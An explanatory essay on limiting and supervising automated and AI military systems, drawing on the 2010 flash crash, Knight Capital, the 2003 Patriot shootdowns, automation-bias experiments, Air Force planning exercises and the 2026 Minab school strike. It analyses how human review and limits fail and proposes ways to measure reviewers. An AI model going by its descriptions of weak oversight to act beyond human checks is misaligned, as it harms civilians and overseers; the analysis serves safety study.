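Finance has more experience than any other field with fast automated systems competing with each other. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. As Scharre recounts, regulators first blamed a program that completed a sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours, setting off rapid selling by other programs. Researchers have since disputed this, and prosecutors charged a London trader with market manipulation that had contributed to the crash.

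The main futures market stopped falling after an automatic five-second pause, which gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover. But the pause covered only that market, and some individual shares kept falling, a few of them to one cent. Exchanges later reversed much of the harm by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, whereas the harm from a missile strike can't be reversed.

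Regulators then introduced more circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre notes that smaller crashes continued, and that on one day in August 2015 circuit breakers tripped more than 1,000 times. It is hard to tell how much they help, since we can't know how the same day would have gone without them. They can also backfire. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after it closed the markets early on two of its first four days. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from doing so. An enemy who knows a weapon's built-in limits can similarly plan around them.

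The losses at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, show why a limit has to be automatic. On 1 August 2012 the firm began using new software for its eight order-routing servers, but a technician had failed to install it on one of them. An instruction meant for the new software activated an old, unused program on that server. While processing 212 customer orders, the server produced about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) later order against the firm. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

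All three factors in the harm measure went wrong. The server could trade without limit, so *r* was very large. Automated emails had mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, which increased *t*. Then, while looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. The old program began running on those too, raising *n* from one to eight.

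Knight had a $2 million cap on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the cap wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders. A rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. If the software had checked the account's cap before each order, it would have stopped trading almost at once, without anyone having to understand the fault.

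### Turning high stakes into low stakes

In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a problem low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much. People can then notice the system's mistakes while it is in use and correct it with further training before the mistakes add up to anything serious. In a high-stakes problem, a few bad decisions can do irreparable harm before anyone has time to retrain the system.

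A problem is low-stakes if the harm measure *H* is tolerable, so limits can turn a high-stakes problem into a low-stakes one. Suppose a new recogniser is wrong on 10% of its strikes and officers need three days to confirm what it hit. An army that launches 500 drones a day will make 150 wrong strikes before it finds out. If it starts with 20 a day, it will make six. Six wrong strikes may still kill many people, so the limit reduces the stakes without making them low. But the army can then stop, retrain the model and try again.

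This works only if people can find out about the mistakes. A drone that explodes on its target can't send back a picture of the wreckage, and jamming may cut off the video before impact. If nobody learns that the system mistook buses for armoured carriers, limiting launches to 20 drones a day only spreads the same harm over more time.

A system's good record under tight limits is also limited evidence of how it will perform when people relax them. Moving from 20 drones to 500 is a distribution shift. The drones may get in each other's way, and an enemy who ignored the first 20 will start working on countermeasures. Each step needs its own period of checking, which an army under attack may feel it doesn't have time for.

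Some decisions can't be tried on a small scale first. A government can't launch a small part of a nuclear retaliation to find out whether the warning was right. It can only limit the system's authority by treating its output as advice. The outcome then depends on the people who receive that advice.

### Where limits fail

A limit works only if the system can reliably detect when it has reached that limit. A boundary on a map is useless if a drone's satellite navigation is off by 5 kilometres, and an enemy can cause that error on purpose. Engineers can make the drone turn back when its navigation signals disagree, but an enemy can then force it back by jamming those signals. The safety mechanism can also break. Scharre describes how a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant opened in 1979 to relieve pressure, as intended, and then stuck open, letting a third of the reactor's cooling water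 escape.

A safe fallback may not exist. If a ship's missile defence reaches its limit and stops, the next missile gets through. Directive 3000.09 reflects this by exempting some defences against sudden or massed attacks from its senior review. To qualify, they must have an operator supervising them, defend places or vehicles, and fire only at objects, not people. One solution is to restrict the system further instead of stopping it. For example, a defence system that has lost contact with its crew might fire only at objects moving too fast to be airliners and heading straight for the ship. It would miss some slower threats, so the navy has to decide beforehand whether to accept that risk.

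Small harms can add up even if every system stays within its limits. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. With 60 batteries and 41,000 allied flights, there were millions of chances for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft. Scharre calculates that a weapon that was wrong once in 10,000 such encounters could cause hundreds of friendly losses in a major campaign. A cap on each weapon therefore needs to be combined with a cap on the total across all weapons. Keeping a running total requires communication, which jamming may prevent, but an army can also set the maximum before launch. If it will accept at most 50 strikes, it can send 500 drones to search and arm only 50.

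Limits are hardest to apply in war, because nobody can make both sides stop at once. A stock exchange can halt all trading at the same moment, so no trader loses by stopping. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that rival autonomous weapons might react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can intervene, which he called a "flash war", and that nobody has a good way to pause the fighting. An army can program its own weapons to pause, but the enemy's weapons will keep firing. If both sides expect this, each has a reason to loosen its limits first. They could agree on common limits in peacetime, but software is hard to inspect, and either side could remove its limits with an update on the first day of the war.

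## Can a person in charge serve as the safeguard?

The most common limit on a military AI system is a person who must approve its actions or can stop them. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that official US policy does not require humans to stay "in the loop", though American officers often say they must. Directive 3000.09 calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise that judgement before each strike, while the system is running, or before anyone launches it.

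### What each form of supervision demands

| Form of supervision | What the person does | Time it takes | What the person must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Checks every proposed strike before it happens | Enough to check each one | Facts about that target, preferably from a source the system did not use |
| Watching, with power to stop | Monitors a system that acts unless somebody intervenes | Enough to notice a fault, understand it and stop the system | What a fault looks like on the screen |
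| Setting the task in advance | Chooses the type of target, area and period | Hours or days before launch, none afterwards | How the system will behave in conditions it has yet to meet |

An officer who needs two minutes to check a proposed strike can approve 30 an hour. An army that wants 300 an hour needs ten such officers or shorter checks. One person can watch many systems at once, but attention drifts when nothing happens for hours. If a system will fire in 60 seconds, an operator who takes 30 seconds to notice a fault, 20 to understand it and 15 to stop the system is five seconds too late.

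A commander who sets the task in advance has the most time to think but must predict how the system will behave in unfamiliar conditions, which is hard for the same reasons that the system is hard to test.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq. The first two were the crew of a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. According to the inquiry summary that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about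 a minute to decide whether to fire, and they decided to do so.

A person approved this shot, but the crew had little to help them question the computer's classification. Its criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered false alarms only briefly. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed.

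On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew could have stopped it but did not realise they needed to.

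The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In the 2003 Iraq war, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft made 41,000 flights. If the computer had mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, 41 of the 50 missile symbols would have been friendly aircraft. Crews who had learned in exercises full of enemy missiles to trust the symbol would have been wrong about four times in five.

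### Experiments on over-trust

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues measured something close to this in 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. These doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice was always correct.

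The trial doesn't show how much of that gap comes from over-trust. The comparison group received correct advice, so the other doctors missed some useful help as well as receiving harmful advice. A third group working without advice would have separated the two effects.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) came closer to the military case. Volunteers saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one of them from memory and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and the volunteers could change their answer. They were right about 70% of the time at first, but they usually gave way when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell to about 50%. The volunteers were not soldiers, and people who are unsure have some reason to listen to a second opinion. But the volunteers could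 not tell that the robot's opinion was worthless, and an officer with a new targeting system may be in the same position.

People can also trust a machine too little. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a pilot in a DARPA test who was convinced that an AI assistant was dangerous and switched it off before it could help. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones with advice from either a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to use its advice, those who knew a little were most prone to over-trust it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short course could therefore make operators more likely to over-trust AI.

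### Reviewing ten plans in eight seconds

In summer 2025 the US Air Force held an exercise called DASH-2, in which seven teams had two weeks to build AI tools for matching aircraft and weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. The tools were about 400 times as fast per plan.

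Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day. He blamed the errors partly on the two-week deadline, and concluded that for the foreseeable future a person would have to check the plans. His remarks included no figure for the share of bad plans.

If an officer needs five minutes to check each of the tool's ten plans properly, checking them all takes 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff took to write three of their own. The officer could check only the most promising plan in about five minutes, but would have to rely on the tool's ranking or a quick glance to choose it. A glance would probably catch an absurd plan but miss a sensible-looking one that uses the wrong sensor for the weather.

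Software could check some of these details instead. A rule against infrared weapons in thick cloud is easy to write once somebody has thought of it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, suggests keeping uses narrow enough that people still have a good idea of what the answer should look like. That restriction gives up some of the benefit, because commanders would most like a machine to find plans nobody expected.

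The people who check the plans make mistakes too. After the next exercise, DASH-3, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of those by human staff. Using only the best of several tools favors the machines, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On a well-defined planning task, a person's approval may be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

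### The school in Minab

Planning tools of this kind were already used in the war with Iran. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven found targets, selected the unit best placed to strike each one and generated plans of attack. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*; the school in Minab was one of the first targets hit.

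Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 125 people one eight-hour shift. The American military could have assigned that many people, and it had identified the Minab compound, a fixed site, years earlier. Haste on the day therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

By 2019 an analyst had noticed changes at the site and recorded them in an intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. But nobody had connected that tool to the official target database, a 1980s system that still depends on manual entry. People reviewed the building several times without updating its record. Better information was easy to find. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Google Earth showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings, according to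 Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

Press accounts describe two different failures. In July, CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly warned that old intelligence needed checking, and senior officers had ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting on the inquiry, says that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated data. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

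Both accounts could be true, since they may concern different software or different people. In the first, officers dismissed a warning, while in the second they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. More warnings would help with the second problem but could make the first worse, because people who see hundreds of alerts learn to click past them.

How much AI contributed is still unproven. Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site is compatible with retired general David Petraeus's belief that a person made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Early reports focused on the Claude model, but Defense One (2026) points out that Claude is only one part of Maven. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates the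 findings, which also include flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts.

In late October the Pentagon had still not published the inquiry, so outsiders don't know whether Maven added anything to the old database entry, or whether officers would have struck the site without it. The Decoder also notes that it is unclear whether anyone did an optional check on the underlying intelligence. Stale data can cause such a disaster without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mislocated a target and military databases didn't show where the embassy had moved.

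Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could work if the AI compares each target with sources the database does not use, such as public maps. Officers would then have less reason to check the targets themselves, because they would have better grounds for trusting the system.

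### Vasankari's paradox

Vasankari sees a general problem here. An army will field a system only if it seems highly reliable, but the more reliable it seems, the less its supervisors question it. Checking everything would remove the speed that justified having the system, but supervisors who check little mostly serve to take the blame when something goes wrong.

Suppose a system is wrong about a share *e* of targets and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors. The share of targets struck in error is then

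$e(1-c)$

Suppose a targeting system is wrong 10% of the time and alert reviewers catch 90% of its errors, so 1% of strikes are wrong. Engineers then cut the system's error rate to 1%. Because the reviewers now see only one error in 100 targets, they relax and catch only 20% of the errors. That leaves 0.8% of strikes wrong, so a tenfold drop in the system's error rate has reduced wrong strikes by only a fifth.

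Vasankari proposes that supervisors stop trying to retrace the machine's reasoning and instead consider what information they have that the machine lacks. This suits people better because few officers can follow what happens inside a neural network, but many know that a friendly aircraft is due back or that a building has changed hands. Petrov did something similar in 1983 when he considered that the satellites were new.

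But the right knowledge has to reach the right person. In Minab, the analyst who made the 2019 note knew something that was missing from the database. The officers who approved the strike apparently didn't know it, so they would have had nothing to add. Vasankari suggests that if a person can't add information in time, the decision may count as the best possible in the circumstances. That seems reasonable when a missile is about to hit a ship, but too generous when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. If nobody has independent information about such a target, the officer should find some before approving the strike.

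### Pressure to remove the person

Some defence researchers think safety should not depend on human control. Balis and O'Neill, writing for RUSI, argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer adequate, because AI is spreading through all of command and will not remain a separate device that somebody can oversee. They also expect that closer oversight of the technology would not prevent its misuse. Vasankari adds that people judge machines by a standard they never apply to each other, and that software does not get tired, frightened or angry. Officers, like the software, have no experience of a war that has never happened.

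Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if rivals handed decisions to machines that decided faster but worse. The prospect of a faster enemy gives each side a reason to remove people from decisions, and the same reason to loosen its other limits.

The argument is strongest where seconds decide the outcome. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since the 1980s because no crew could react in time. The argument is much weaker for planned attacks on fixed sites, where an extra hour rarely matters. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and that the Iran war had not supported this view. The war was still going on nearly nine months and many thousands of strikes after it began.

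Scharre also thinks people are better than AI systems at following vague orders. A commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war, and they will usually work out what that means on the spot. Scharre is unsure whether an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way. In a crisis, this understanding may matter more than speed, since the wrong shot could start a war that both sides are trying to avoid.

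### The 2026 dispute over reliability

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude model the Pentagon was already using, fell out publicly over this question. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

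OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in the same week. OpenAI says the contract bars using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The scope of this ban therefore depends partly on how the Pentagon revises Directive 3000.09.

Neither side gave a failure rate for any weapon or task, so their statements do little to settle how reliable the models are. New Lines Institute (2026) supports Amodei's side in stronger terms, arguing that even the most capable models cannot be trusted without supervision wherever a failure would cause harm. Waymo's safety record is a good counterexample, although its cars do a single task that the company could measure over millions of miles. The dispute was also about large general models. Many of the drones in Ukraine that can steer themselves to a target use small image recognisers,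 and evidence about Claude is of little use in judging those.

### Learning from a single disaster

An army can't wait for more strikes like Minab in order to learn how to prevent them. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, 1991) describes how organisations learn more from a rare event by recording many aspects of it, not just the outcome, and by having people with different interests interpret it. Organisations can also study events that nearly happened and imagine others that might have.

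The paper warns that such lessons are ambiguous. A near miss can be evidence of danger, because disaster came close, or of safety, because somebody prevented it. The Petrov incident supports both readings. An organisation can also settle on a shared story that doesn't help it predict anything. "Humans, not AI" and "the Pentagon blames AI" are both such stories, and keeping the inquiry secret makes it harder for outsiders to test either.

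The British inquiry into the Tornado is a better model. From one shootdown, it identified broad classification rules, missing radios, a silent transponder and training that neglected false alarms. Each of these is far more common than a shootdown, so an army can look for and count them. The equivalent after Minab would be to draw 300 records at random from the target database and check each against recent imagery. If 15 were out of date, the rate would be about 5%, or some 650 records in a list of 13,000 targets.

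Armies could measure their reviewers in a similar way. Airports insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff watch, partly to keep them alert and partly to record how many they miss. In training, an army could slip known errors, such as a clinic with an old military label, into the list of targets that officers approve, and count how many they catch. The army could then measure *c*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, instead of assuming it, at least for the kinds of error it planted.
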